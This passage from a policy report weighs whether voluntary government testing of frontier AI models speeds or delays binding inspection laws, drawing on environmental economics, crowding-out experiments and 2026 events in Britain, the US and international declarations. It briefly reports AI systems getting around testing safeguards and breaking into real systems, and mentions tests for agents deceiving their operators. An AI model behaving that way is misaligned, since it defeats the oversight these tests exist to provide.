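Each state whose membership is essential to a treaty has to make its own calculation. China can download the Network's guidance and software, but its officials gain no practice in the joint tests and may distrust methods that its rivals designed. If China also started with B = 10 and C = 12, and the Network lowered C by only 1, C would still exceed B and China would reject the treaty. The Network could therefore persuade all its members to join a treaty and still not produce one that covers the main rivals.

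### Why companies accept voluntary burdens

Companies may have a future law in mind when they choose how much to do voluntarily. Segerson and Miceli (1997), in *Voluntary Approaches to Environmental Protection*, modelled a regulator and a polluter who negotiate an agreement while a law remains possible. The polluter accepts a voluntary burden if it costs less than the law would on average.

Suppose compulsory testing would cost a developer $100 million and has a 60% chance of becoming law if the developer refuses to cooperate. A developer that cared only about its expected cost would accept a voluntary programme costing up to $60 million. If the chance of a law fell to 20%, that limit would fall to $20 million. The regulator may also accept less than the law would require, because it can be sure of an agreement but not of a law.

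Segerson and Miceli found that when only one company is involved, there is always an agreement that benefits both sides. A more likely law generally leads to a more demanding agreement, and a sufficiently likely one can lead to the best outcome for society, but doesn't always. With several companies, each may hope that the others will do enough to prevent a law, which makes an agreement less likely. The model takes the chance of a law as given, as does their 1998 journal article, *Voluntary Environmental Agreements*.

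That chance depends partly on whether citizens demand a law. *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare* (Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett, 2000) starts from the fact that political campaigns cost citizens time and money. Companies can prevent a campaign by doing enough voluntarily that what citizens would still gain from a law is worth less than the cost of campaigning for it. If a law would be worth 10 to citizens and a campaign would cost them 3, companies have to provide slightly more than 7 voluntarily, but if a campaign would cost 8, slightly more than 2 is enough.

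Maxwell and colleagues tested the idea on American companies' releases of toxic chemicals. They measured the threat of regulation by membership of conservation groups, and found that companies cut their releases when the threat grew. But companies may do no more than necessary. Suijs and Wielhouwer (2019), in *Disclosure policy choices under regulatory threat*, modelled firms that publish information to avoid stricter disclosure rules, and found that they mostly publish just enough to avoid them.

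Citizens who decide not to campaign are not necessarily worse off, because they save the cost of the campaign and still get most of what they wanted. This holds only if they can tell how much the companies are doing. Citizens can measure pollution or look it up in public registers, but they can't easily judge tests of AI models when the terms are secret and the results unpublished. A developer might therefore prevent a campaign by doing less than citizens would accept if they knew the facts.

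Regulators may also try less hard to get a law. Fleckinger and Glachant (2010), in *Negotiating a Voluntary Agreement when Firms Self-Regulate*, described a game in three steps:

1. The company decides how much pollution to cut on its own.
2. The regulator tries to negotiate a voluntary agreement for a larger cut.
3. If they cannot agree, the regulator asks the legislature for a compulsory limit. It can raise the chance of success by collecting evidence and arguing its case, but this takes effort.

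The more the company has already done, the less a law would add, so the regulator puts less effort into getting one. Suppose a law is worth 10, and securing a probability p that it passes takes 10p² of the regulator's effort, measured in the same units. The regulator does best when 20p, the extra effort per unit of added probability, equals what the law would still add. That makes p 10 ÷ 20, or 50%, if the company has done nothing, and 6 ÷ 20, or 30%, if it has already provided 4 of the 10.

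Fleckinger and Glachant conclude that a company's own early efforts leave society worse off if a voluntary agreement follows, because the company can then insist on a weaker agreement. If the regulator can only legislate, the same efforts leave society better off. AI developers test their own models and also make agreements with governments, so they fit the first case. However, the result depends on the assumptions. If the regulator can influence how strict a law is but not whether it passes, the early efforts neither help nor harm society overall.

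Other economists are more favourable to voluntary agreements. *Voluntary Agreements under Endogenous Legislative Threats* models a contest between green and polluting lobbies, in which an agreement always improves on the compulsory limit. *Private Politics and Public Regulation*, which adds boycotts by activists, finds that self-regulation saves administrative costs but leads to delays.

A government may also set up a voluntary testing programme because it cannot pass a binding law, in which case the programme has not delayed one. Lyon (2000), in *Self-Regulation, Taxation and Public Voluntary Environmental Agreements*, suggests that governments may use voluntary agreements, a weak tool, when political opposition has made a tax impossible. Böhringer and Rutherford report that campaigns for voluntary agreements led several wealthy countries to suspend plans for carbon dioxide taxes, which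 looks like evidence of delay. But they also report that governments were increasingly reluctant to impose such measures because they feared losing production and jobs, so some of those taxes might have failed anyway.

If the theory of threats is right, developers will give the Network's institutes the best access when a law is likely, and worse access once that threat has passed. *Voluntary Pollution Control under Threat of Regulation* (Segerson 2018) cites several scholars who hold that voluntary approaches work best under a strong threat. Anthropic offered Mythos to the EU's cybersecurity agency shortly before European enforcement began, which fits this view but does not prove it. A government that promised never to legislate would probably weaken its own voluntary tests.

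### Experiments on crowding out

Malhotra, Monin and Tomz (2018), in *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?*, ran experiments to test how American voters, environmental activists and government officials responded to companies' voluntary environmental programmes. Fairly modest programmes made all three groups less inclined to seek much stricter government rules. The effect was strongest when every company in an industry took part.

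Malhotra and colleagues' experiment is the closest to the situation in AI, because it studied voluntary action by companies and its participants included officials. Five major American developers have testing agreements with their government, so voters could easily think the whole industry takes part. The results suggest that a programme that appears to cover the whole industry would reduce support for a law more than one with obvious gaps.

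*Household behaviour crowds out support for climate change policy* (Werfel, 2017) examines how people's own actions affect their support for government policy. In surveys of more than 14,000 people in Japan, a randomly chosen group reported what they had done to save energy after the Fukushima nuclear accident. They were then less likely than the others to support a higher carbon tax, and the effect was larger among people who had done more. Werfel attributes this to a sense that progress was already sufficient. Staff at a ministry that runs an AI testing institute might feel similarly satisfied with their own efforts, but citizens make no comparable effort because they do not test AI models themselves.

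The psychologists and economists Hagmann, Ho and Loewenstein published a set of six experiments in 2019 that give the most detailed picture. They asked participants about a carbon tax and about a "nudge", a mild measure that would sign households up for renewable energy unless they opted out. In some experiments, they compared people who could choose only the tax with people who could choose the tax, the nudge, both or neither. In others, they changed which policy people considered first. Support for the tax fell in every comparison:

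| Participants in the comparison | Tax alone or first | With the nudge available or first |
|---|---|---|
| 201 people | 70% | 55% |
| 401 people | 72% | 63% |
| 399 people who read about the tax's cost to households | 46% | 38% |
| About 400 people, with the same emphasis on cost | 45% | 26% |
| 409 people | 61% | 43% |
| 321 graduates of a public policy school | 76% | 59% |
| 379 people | 70% | 60% |

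Chance could explain each of the declines in the second, third and last rows. Across all the environmental experiments, however, the average effect was 0.30 standard deviations, which is modest but very unlikely to be due to chance. The nudge reduced support for a tax only when it addressed the same problem as the tax. When Hagmann and colleagues offered a nudge towards retirement saving instead, support for the carbon tax stayed at about 44%. Among the general public, a retirement nudge reduced support for higher social security taxes from 59% to 41%.

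Expertise did not prevent the effect. More than half of the policy graduates said they had influenced public policy in a current or past job, yet the group's support for the carbon tax fell by 17 points. They also rated the nudge as slightly more effective than the tax, although the tax would cut emissions far more. In the benefit-and-cost model, they overestimated b.

The last experiment tested whether better information would correct this. Hagmann and colleagues told some participants that the nudge would have only a small effect on total emissions. Support for the carbon tax was then 72%, compared with 60% among people who heard about the nudge without this information. Support for the nudge hardly changed. Telling people that the government could use the revenue to lower other taxes raised support for the tax by a similar amount. An institute could likewise explain what its tests don't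 cover without making people think the tests are useless.

When people considered the nudge first, they supported the tax less, but considering the tax first did not reduce support for the nudge. If legislators behaved the same way, voluntary testing would be more likely to weaken support for compulsory access than a debate on compulsory access would be to weaken support for voluntary testing.

The journal article *Priming for individual energy efficiency action crowds out support* (2022) found crowding out again, in a survey of 1,846 owners of small rural properties in New Zealand. Landcare Research, a research institute there, asked them about national environmental policy after some had read about the importance of saving energy and reducing waste at home. Those who had read the text gave less support to climate policy for farming, and the effect was greater than for biodiversity policy.

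Other researchers have found that voluntary action does little to reduce support for binding rules, or even increases it. *Moderating spillover* reports that people who think about their own green behaviour rarely become less supportive of climate policy. Support fell only under certain conditions, one being that individuals rather than industry would bear the policy's cost. Two 2019 studies found that when companies announced better practices, public support for a law requiring those practices could rise, depending on people's politics. The companies' action may have convinced some people that the problem was serious.

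These contrary findings matter for AI because companies would bear most of the direct cost of compulsory inspection. A voter who dislikes a carbon tax has a personal reason to hope that a nudge will be enough, but few voters would pay anything noticeable for inspections of Anthropic or Google. Crowding out among the public may therefore be weaker than in the carbon tax experiments. It could be stronger among ministers, who would have to fund an inspectorate and argue with the companies.

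All of these experiments measured what people said in a survey, usually moments after they had read about a voluntary measure. The effect might fade within weeks, or grow if companies repeated the message for years. A drop in support also does not always change policy. A fall from 70% to 55% leaves a majority in favour, and governments often ignore majorities on issues that few voters consider urgent.

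No published experiment appears to have tested whether news of government AI testing reduces support for compulsory testing. Such an experiment would be cheap. Researchers could tell one group about the national institutes' work, a second about both the work and its limits, and a third nothing. If 70% of the third group supported compulsory testing, about 1,400 people in each group would give an 80% chance of detecting a fall of 5 percentage points. The experiment should also include officials and legislative staff, since they have more influence than most voters on the timing of a law.

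Governments may also reduce crowding out by describing voluntary measures as steps towards a larger goal, as Raimi (2021) recommends in *How to encourage pro-environmental behaviors without crowding out public support*. The Network could describe its joint tests as preparation for compulsory inspections. The American government currently does almost the reverse by linking its participation to voluntary industry standards.

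### Soft law as a first step

Legal scholars use the term soft law for international arrangements that lack some of the force of a full treaty. Kenneth Abbott and Duncan Snidal gave an influential defence of it in *Hard and Soft Law in International Governance* (2000). They described three ways in which an arrangement can be hard or soft:

- obligation, or how far states are legally bound
- precision, or how clearly the rules state what they must do
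- delegation, or how much authority states give to a third party, such as a court or an inspectorate

An arrangement can be legally binding without being precise. The 1985 Vienna Convention on the ozone layer, for instance, was a binding treaty but set no reduction targets for particular chemicals. The Montreal Protocol added precise limits two years later.

Abbott and Snidal argued that governments often have good reasons to start with soft law. Hard law takes longer to negotiate and limits states' independence more. It is also risky when nobody knows how a problem will develop, because a government may end up bound by a bad rule. Soft law lets states try out an arrangement, learn from it and harden it later. But Abbott and Snidal believed that soft law was often the better permanent choice, and not always a stage on the way to a treaty.

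In the benefit-and-cost model, soft law mainly lowers the cost (C). It also makes estimates of both the benefit (B) and C more accurate, which can lead governments to adopt a good rule or reject a bad one. The July 2026 guidance made the Network's methods more precise, but the Network has not moved towards obligation or delegation.

In *Hard vs. Soft Law* (2010), Gregory Shaffer and Mark Pollack, like Verdier, concentrated on conflicts over who gains and who loses. They argued that hard and soft law, which scholars usually treated as alternatives or partners, could also undermine each other. If powerful states want roughly the same outcome, soft law can fill gaps in a treaty or prepare for one. If they disagree about who should bear the costs, each will promote the forum and the kind of law that favours its position.

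Shaffer and Pollack's main example is the dispute between the United States and the European Union over genetically modified food. The Codex Alimentarius Commission had long written voluntary food standards. From 1995, a World Trade Organization agreement gave those standards legal weight, because a country that followed them had a strong defence in a trade dispute. Governments then fought much harder over the content of the standards. In their account, the conflict also made the binding trade rules less clear and the tribunals more cautious in applying them.

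The same could happen to the Network. Its members can agree on technical guidance fairly easily while nobody has to follow it. If a treaty used that guidance to judge whether a developer had broken a limit, a sentence about prompts or time limits could determine whether a company may release a product. Governments would then send lawyers and trade officials to meetings that technical staff now attend. The prospect of a binding rule could therefore slow the technical work that the rule would depend on. Negotiators might reduce this risk by waiting for the Network to finish its basic methods before choosing which ones the treaty will use.

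Shaffer and Pollack would expect rivals like the United States and China to use soft law against each other. China could promote its own testing standards through another institution, and each side could cite its own voluntary standards as a reason to reject the other's treaty proposals. Soft law is more likely to lead to hard law among Britain, Canada and Japan, which have less to lose to each other.

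### What each theory predicts

The theories lead to different expectations about what governments and developers will do:

| Theory | Evidence for it | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary testing makes binding checks cheaper | New laws use the institutes' methods and staff | Legislators create new bodies and ignore the existing methods |
| Companies cooperate to avoid a law | Access improves when a law looks likely and worsens when it fails | Access does not change with the prospects of a law |
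| Voluntary testing crowds out law | Officials who had supported a law postpone it and cite existing tests | Support for a law rises as people learn about the tests |
| Voluntary agreements follow political failure | Legislators had abandoned a law before voluntary testing began | A law with strong support stalls only after testing begins |
| Soft law is a first step | Rules become more precise, then compulsory, and keep much of their wording | Rules remain optional for many years after methods have matured |
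| Rival states turn soft law against hard law | Technical disputes grow when guidance acquires legal force, and rivals set up competing forums | Rivals adopt common methods even when the results could hurt their companies |

If a country has run voluntary tests of AI models for three years and still has no binding law, the tests may have crowded out a law, or a law may never have had a chance. The order of events can help to separate these explanations. The evidence for crowding out is much stronger if a bill had enough votes before ministers began to praise voluntary tests than if no bill had been drafted.

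Public statements are weaker evidence, because a minister who opposes a law for other reasons can still cite voluntary tests as a convenient argument against it. Internal documents showing that the tests had changed the minister's mind would be more persuasive. So would evidence that legislators who had already voted for a compulsory rule reversed their position after a voluntary agreement.

Comparisons between countries can mislead in the opposite direction. Governments that worry most about AI are more likely both to set up a testing institute and to pass a law. Countries with institutes could therefore have more binding rules even if the institutes had slowed those rules down. A better comparison would check whether a government's plans for a law became stronger or weaker after voluntary testing began.

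## What governments with AI evaluators did next

Britain is the clearest test of whether voluntary testing delays a binding law. Its government set up one of the first testing institutes and later promised a binding law on the most powerful models, but had not introduced one by December 2026. The American case is harder to interpret because Congress passed no compulsory testing rule, while several states passed AI safety laws.

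### Britain's promise of a binding law

British ministers were reluctant to legislate on AI even before the government could test models. In March 2023 a government white paper proposed leaving AI to existing regulators, without a new law. A month later the government announced the team that became the AI Security Institute. In October, a week before the Bletchley summit, the prime minister, Rishi Sunak, said Britain would not rush to regulate, asked how anyone could write sensible laws for something they did not yet fully understand, and said the government was instead building its own ability to evaluate models.

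In its February 2024 response to the consultation on the white paper, Sunak's government accepted that all countries would eventually have to legislate, once they understood the risks better. It said it would consider binding duties for developers of the most capable models if, among other conditions, it was not confident that all these developers would carry out voluntary measures effectively. Under that condition, good voluntary testing weakens the case for a law, much as the theory of crowding out predicts, but a major developer's refusal to take part strengthens it.

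Labour, then in opposition, went further in its June 2024 manifesto, promising binding regulation of the few companies that develop the most powerful models. After winning the July election, it said in the King's Speech, which sets out a government's plans for new laws, that it would seek to establish suitable legislation, but the accompanying list of bills did not include one on AI. That November the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, told a Financial Times conference that a bill in the next year would turn the companies' voluntary testing agreements into legal duties and give the institute more independence from ministers.

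Kyle's plan is the best British evidence that voluntary testing can help a binding rule. The institute was a year old when Kyle, the minister responsible for it, treated its agreements almost as a first draft of the law.

The bill would have required companies to hand over large models to the institute for testing. The Guardian reported in February 2025 that ministers had meant to publish it before Christmas but had put it off until the summer. Its Labour sources said the government wanted to align with Donald Trump's new administration and feared making Britain less attractive to AI companies. In June 2025 the newspaper reported a further delay of at least a year, because Kyle now wanted a broader bill that would cover AI companies' use of copyrighted work. He moved to another department in September 2025.

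Andy Burnham, who became prime minister in July 2026, wanted Britain to broker a worldwide AI agreement, according to *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency* (Stanciuc, 2026). He said Britain's expertise, including the institute's, could make the country an "honest broker". Warnings from people who knew the technology had made him reconsider, but he also planned to assure Trump that Britain would take a measured approach.

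Meanwhile, pressure for a domestic law was growing. The Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), published in September, called the existing law "patchy and confused" and urged immediate action. The committee of MPs and peers was mainly concerned with discrimination, privacy and the lack of redress for people harmed by AI, problems that tests for hacking or biological weapons do little to address. A month later, *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026) reported that the government was struggling to agree on how far the rules should go and which risks they should cover.

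### The Manchester Compact

At the end of November the institute sent Burnham a letter about the growing risks of AI, which he asked it to publish. On 30 November he told a committee of senior MPs that AI might soon be able to improve itself with little or no human involvement. Britain chairs the G20 group of large economies in 2027, and he said he would use that position to seek a "Manchester Compact" on AI safety. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) lists four guardrails for it:

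- AI does what people want, and they can tell when it is going wrong and step in.
- Developers are open about the risks they know of and report incidents quickly.
- Independent experts can check that developers are managing the risks.
- The public can be confident that AI is a force for good and that bad actors cannot get hold of it.

The institute will publish details of new international standards before the G20 meeting in Miami, and Burnham has offered the institute's help to other countries. On 2 December, Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reported that the British government would seek international agreement before introducing a dedicated AI law.

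Only the third guardrail comes close to binding verification. It implies that experts get access, but it does not specify who chooses the model, what standard the experts apply or what happens if a developer refuses. The institute's new standards could supply part of the answer by stating how much dangerous capability is too much, which the Network's members have left open since 2024.

A G20 compact would improve on the Network's membership, because the United States and China both belong to the G20. It would probably be weaker, though, because G20 declarations are not legally binding and the group works by consensus, so a government that disliked inspections could insist on weaker wording without leaving.

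Barker (2026) writes in *What can Andy Burnham actually do about AI risks?* that Burnham will host the summit in Manchester in November 2027, though his timetable could still shift dramatically. That date is three years and four months after the King's Speech. If ministers waited for the summit before drafting a bill, Britain could hardly have compulsory testing before 2028. They could instead draft the bill while they negotiate, and a finished bill might help them by showing other governments that Britain was ready to accept the duties it proposed.

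For now, Britain still relies on companies' consent. Burnham asked the companies to be transparent and offered the institute's help in evaluating their models. The announcement does not mention an AI bill, but in it he promised to pass a cybersecurity bill with tougher fines. The bill would require essential services such as health, energy and water to report serious attacks within 24 hours. The government was therefore ready to impose duties on organisations that suffer AI-enabled attacks while it negotiated with the companies whose models might make such attacks easier.

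### Why Britain waited

British governments gave a different reason for each delay. Sunak's government said nobody understood the risks well enough. In 2025 the reasons were first American policy and the fear of losing investment, then copyright. In late 2026 the reason was the search for an international agreement. Only Sunak's government used testing as a reason to wait. Kyle wanted to base a law on it, and Burnham used it as a credential in diplomacy.

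The order of events also makes it less likely that crowding out was the main cause. Sunak's government had decided against a new law before it had evaluators. Labour promised binding rules seven months after the institute was set up, so the party evidently did not think the institute's tests made a law unnecessary.

In September 2026, Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 to its partners without British testing. If ministers had delayed the bill mainly because voluntary tests seemed good enough, losing access to a leading model should have led them to revive it. Instead they put international agreement first. Three months is a short time to change a legislative programme, and a British law might not have secured the model anyway, since the US government can block foreign access. Still, the ministers' response suggests that relations with the United States mattered more to them than the quality of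 the tests.

The institute may have contributed to the delay, because it gives ministers something to offer when MPs ask what they are doing. The latest Budget put another £500 million into measures that include testing advanced AI, improving cyber defences and protecting schools, hospitals and councils. But the institute's letter to Burnham may have worked against delay by alarming him.

### The White House accord

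In the United States, President Biden used a defence production law in October 2023 to order developers of the largest AI models to report their safety test results to the government. Trump revoked the order on his first day in office in January 2025 but left the voluntary testing agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI in place. The order had required companies to report results but not to admit inspectors, so it was only a small part of binding verification. Voluntary testing did not cause the repeal, because Trump had campaigned on a promise to cancel the order.

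Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with Trump on 29 September 2026. The accord added outside checks to the voluntary system. Reuters reported its first deadlines on 3 December. The companies are to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December, and minimum standards for their internal controls are due by 31 January 2027.

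The companies are therefore due to choose their auditors a month before they have the standards. An auditor can begin by checking whether a company follows its own safety policy, but a company with a weak policy would pass easily. The January standards could correct this if they are demanding. Because the accord is voluntary, a company that missed either date would not be breaking the law.

The accord makes the companies' promises more precise, which is one way soft law can harden. It also gives opponents of a law a new argument, that Congress should wait to see what the auditors find. That argument would be stronger if the first reports looked thorough, and much weaker if a company failed to hire an auditor.

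American officials have not usually defended this approach by claiming that existing tests are enough. Roll Call's *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (2026) describes the White House and some Republicans in Congress as focused on voluntary standards and self-regulation, which suggests that they would have opposed a compulsory rule even without government evaluators. Competition with China is another likely reason. *The Group Chat Where World Leaders Are Racing to Create AI Controls* (Zeff, Hinshaw and Parkinson, 2026) quotes Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, as saying he heard Trump argue that only beating China mattered. Støre was summarizing Trump's views, but his account fits the administration's chip restrictions and its reasons for joining the Network's work.

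### Bills in Congress

The bill that has moved furthest in Congress would write the American testing centre into law without making its tests compulsory. The House science committee voted unanimously on 25 June 2026 for the bill, which was introduced by Jay Obernolte, a California Republican. If it passes, a future president could not close the centre by order. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reports that the bill would authorise $20 million a year from 2027 to 2032, twice the amount Congress provided for 2026.

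Obernolte himself called that sum insufficient. He proposed amendments to give the centre $100 million a year and remove the bill's cap on the number of technical experts it could hire, but withdrew both because nobody yet knew the right figures. The centre's budget would be about a quarter of the British institute's at $20 million and larger than the institute's at $100 million.

The vote shows that it is much easier to agree on evaluators than on duties for developers. The committee approved several other measures the same day, including voluntary resources for documenting AI models and a voluntary programme for tracking their flaws. A permanent centre would make a later testing law easier to introduce, since Congress would not have to create an agency first. But Congress could also settle for the centre as a compromise and not pass a testing law.

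A separate draft that Obernolte is leading with Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, poses a greater risk to binding rules. It would combine a permanent centre with provisions on the safety of advanced models, and override many state AI laws. If the safety provisions were weak, Congress would be strengthening voluntary testing while removing compulsory state rules, though strong provisions could give the whole country better rules than any state has passed.

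In September 2025, US senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act. The bill would bar developers from releasing an advanced model until they had taken part in a federal testing programme, with a penalty of at least $1 million a day for violations. It would place the programme in the Department of Energy, which has long experience with nuclear weapons, rather than in the Commerce Department's centre. The bill is a partial counterexample to the hope that a testing law would simply take over the existing institute.

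Maria Cantwell, the leading Democrat on the Senate commerce committee, co-sponsored a bill earlier in 2026 to write the existing centre into law and have it develop voluntary testing standards. On 7 October she published a framework under which NIST, the centre's parent agency, would set standards for advanced models. The government and outside groups would test those models continuously, and independent audits would check whether developers met the standards. A committee aide told Roll Call that security agencies might be better at tests related to biological or nuclear weapons, while outside testers could examine whether agents deceive their operators.

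Cantwell's shift within a year is the closest American example of a legislator moving from voluntary to compulsory testing, but it does not prove that the first step led to the second. Roll Call links the shift to sharply rising concern about AI safety, and the White House was unlikely to welcome either the standards or the penalties. The framework has no legislative text and does not specify whether violations would bring civil or criminal penalties. Still, Cantwell did not cite the centre's voluntary tests as a reason to wait, and she gave its parent agency a central role in the compulsory system.

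John Thune, the Republican Senate majority leader, said he was working on an AI bill without Cantwell. Ted Cruz, the Republican who chaired the commerce committee, wanted a role for "independent judges" of AI safety and a federal response to the patchwork of state laws. These judges could be outside inspectors with legal powers or auditors hired by companies, which is an important difference.

### Laws in California, New York and Illinois

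The clearest case of an American official mentioning government evaluators while rejecting a binding law is California Governor Gavin Newsom's veto of SB 1047 in September 2024. The bill would have required large developers to adopt safety plans and, from 2026, to hire independent auditors every year. Newsom objected mainly that it singled out models by their size and cost and ignored how people used them. He also wrote that any Californian approach must rest on evidence, and pointed out that the US AI Safety Institute was developing guidance on national security risks. The institute had signed its first testing agreements a month earlier.

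The institute's influence on the veto is hard to judge. Several large AI companies and some prominent Democrats in Congress had opposed the bill, so Newsom had other reasons to reject it. He signed a weaker law, SB 53, exactly a year later. If the institute's work did contribute to the veto, it helped delay the law by a year and remove the compulsory audits, though the audits could equally have been dropped because of the companies.

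SB 53 took effect in January 2026. It requires developers to publish their safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 15 days, and it protects whistleblowers. A framework must explain how the developer takes account of national and international standards, which can give evaluators' guidance some legal relevance, although the developer still decides which standards to follow.

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, will require developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours. Fines reach $1 million for a first violation, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Illinois went further in July 2026, becoming the first state to require annual independent audits of large developers, according to *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) by the law firm Morrison Foerster.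 The audits begin in 2028, two years later than California's vetoed bill would have required them.

None of the three laws gives a government inspector the right to test a model before its release. But voluntary federal testing has not stopped American legislators from passing these compulsory rules, even though most leading developers had testing agreements by the time Illinois acted.

However, the laws came from states, which do not run a national institute, while the federal government runs one and has passed no testing law. This could be because officials became satisfied with tests they were responsible for, or because the states acted where Congress had failed to, as they have on privacy and other subjects. The second explanation requires no psychological effect, and there are far too few states to decide between the two.

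### Laws in other member countries

South Korea is a better counterexample to the idea that institutes delay laws, because its national government has both an institute and a law. It opened its institute in November 2024, and its parliament passed the AI Basic Act a month later. The law, which took effect in January 2026, requires developers of the largest models to assess and manage their risks and gives the institute a legal basis. The penalties are small, though, and the parliament had debated versions of the law for years. The Network first met only weeks before the vote, so it can have done almost nothing to help or hinder the law's passage.

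Japan chose a lighter approach. Its AI law of May 2025 asks companies to cooperate with the government and contains no penalties. Japan already had a testing institute, but it had also long preferred guidance to strict rules for new technology, and that preference alone could explain the choice.

The European Union adopted its AI Act in mid-2024, several months before the Network's members first met, so the Network could not have caused it. But the Commission's powers to enforce the Act against developers of general-purpose models took effect on the planned date. If membership had made European officials less interested in compelling developers, they might well have delayed that date.

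### The September call for control

In September 2026, a group of leaders headed by Støre and President Alexander Stubb of Finland publicly called for compulsory testing. *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026) contains the text and the first list of signatories, dated 21 September. The signatories asked companies to adopt safety protocols that include "mandatory pre-deployment testing and independent evaluation", with enough access for qualified evaluators. They asked governments to coordinate standards and share reports of serious incidents. They also asked UN members to explore an international institution that could set standards, enable verification and bring states together when models pass certain capability levels.

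The leaders addressed their demand for mandatory testing to companies, and no government promised to pass a law that would compel them. UN members are to "explore" an institution, which does not commit any of them to founding one. Still, the leaders called for testing that a developer cannot refuse and for a body able to verify, and neither is in the Network's mission statement.

The first list covers 20 countries and the European Commission. A day later, Stanciuc (2026), in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, counted 21 countries, and by 13 October Komaitis put the number at more than 30. These figures are compatible because the statement remained open for more leaders to endorse, but any comparison of the signatories with the Network needs to specify the date of the count.

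France supported much of the diplomacy but was not one of the original signatories. Zeff and colleagues describe President Emmanuel Macron as part of an emerging alliance on AI controls, and France had asked the UN Security Council to take up AI and security. But Macron's name is not on the first list, and on 22 September Stanciuc named France among the major absentees, together with the United States, China, Britain, Japan and India.

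The table below compares the Network's ten members with the first list of the September call and with the declaration that governments and companies signed in Paris on 9 November.

| Network member | September call, first list | Paris declaration |
|---|---|---|
| Australia | Signed | Not listed |
| Canada | Signed | Signed |
| European Union | Signed by the Commission | Not listed |
| France | Not listed | Signed |
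| Japan | Not listed | Signed |
| Kenya | Signed | Not listed |
| Singapore | Signed | Not listed |
| South Korea | Not listed | Not listed |
| United Kingdom | Not listed | Signed |
| United States | Not listed | Not listed |

Half of the members were on the first list of signatories. Excluding the European Union, 4 of the Network's 9 countries signed (44%), compared with 16 of the other 184 members of the United Nations (about 9%). Countries in the Network were roughly five times as likely to sign, which fits poorly with the view that voluntary testing makes governments content to do without binding rules.

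The comparison is crude, because the Network's countries are mostly rich democracies that already worry about AI, and such countries would be more likely to sign whether or not they belonged to the Network. Eight of the 16 other signatories are represented in the Network through the European Union. Norway, which led the call, is not represented in it. Among the most experienced members, Singapore signed but Britain and the United States did not.

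Economic interest may explain the division better than experience with testing. Kenya, Australia and Singapore mostly use advanced models from foreign companies, so a rule on testing before release would put little burden on their own industries. The United States is home to most of the leading developers, and Britain wants their investment. Canada fits this explanation less well, because it signed despite having a developer of its own, Cohere. Its prime minister, Mark Carney, has also proposed a global "technology stability" body to help set norms and limits.

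The signatories pointed to AI systems that had recently got around testing safeguards and broken into real systems, so part of their case for compulsion came from tests, including ones that went wrong. They did not argue that existing tests made a law unnecessary. They also asked for "trusted evaluation" to be available in every region, and the national institutes are the obvious starting point for that.

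### The Paris declaration

Seven weeks later, governments and companies in Paris agreed on a text that was more detailed but called for less compulsion. The French presidency's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (Élysée, 2026) lists the September call among the efforts that helped prepare for it. The signatories say results are urgently needed on transparency, incident reports, risk management and verification, but the text no longer includes the phrase "mandatory pre-deployment testing."

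In the Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), developers promise to support evaluation by qualified independent experts "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk", and then only "as appropriate and consistent with existing practices and arrangements". This last condition is the most direct sign in these documents that voluntary practice can limit later promises. A developer that now chooses which models to submit could argue that the condition lets it keep doing so. A more generous reading is that the drafters wanted to spare companies from repeating tests already done elsewhere.

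Five governments signed both documents: Bahrain, Canada, Finland, the Netherlands and Norway. They had asked for mandatory testing in September and accepted optional testing in November, probably not because voluntary tests had satisfied them in the meantime. The more obvious difference is that only political leaders signed the September call, while nine companies signed in Paris, including Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. A text that needs a developer's signature will seldom include a duty the developer opposes. The new governments may also have asked for softer wording, since Britain, France and Japan had all stayed off the first September list.

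Other parts of the declaration are stronger. The signatories commit to "strict compliance" with safety standards that national authorities set or recognise, under those authorities' oversight and with independent evaluation. This would be a real obligation in a country with demanding standards, but it has little effect yet in Britain, which has no such law for advanced models. Developers also promise to have ways of shutting down their models, including during training and internal use, and governments promise secure channels for whistleblowers. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the French safety group CeSIA still thought the text was too weak.

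The declaration names the Network. The signatories want it to help make evaluation methods and results more comparable and easier for countries in different regions to use. They also agree to publish their non-sensitive evaluation findings in a standard format and to create a public repository, which could hold benchmarks, attack protocols and stress test results. If they do this, a later inspectorate would have a better record to work from than what the Network's members have published so far, and countries outside the Network could use it too.

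So the same document gives the Network a useful technical task and lets developers keep control over access. Its signatories could still compel access through their own laws or a later agreement. Britain and Norway took a small step in that direction by agreeing on 12 November to deepen cooperation on AI security and international governance, according to the Cabinet Office's *United Kingdom-Norway Joint Statement of intent on Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Norway, unlike Britain, had asked for mandatory testing. The standards Britain brings to the G20 should show whether it has moved closer to Norway's position or still prefers to ask developers for permission.

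## Voluntary audits and trial inspections that led to binding ones

No treaty yet requires states to allow inspections of their AI, but governments have made voluntary checks compulsory in other fields. Aviation safety audits became mandatory in 1999 and shipping audits in 2016. Many states tried out inspections at their own factories before signing the Chemical Weapons Convention, which made them binding. These cases show what a voluntary stage can contribute and which of its practices survive, but they can't show how often voluntary checks stay voluntary, because all three became binding.

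### Aviation audits

The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a United Nations agency, sets safety standards for international flights, and each member state supervises its own airlines, pilots and aircraft. According to ICAO's *Evolution from voluntary assessment to mandatory audits*, some members objected in 1995 that the organisation had no way to ensure that every state did this properly. ICAO began to assess willing states, using voluntary contributions from members. Its assessors examined how governments licensed aviation staff, supervised flight operations and checked that aircraft were airworthy. ICAO gave the results only to the state it had assessed.

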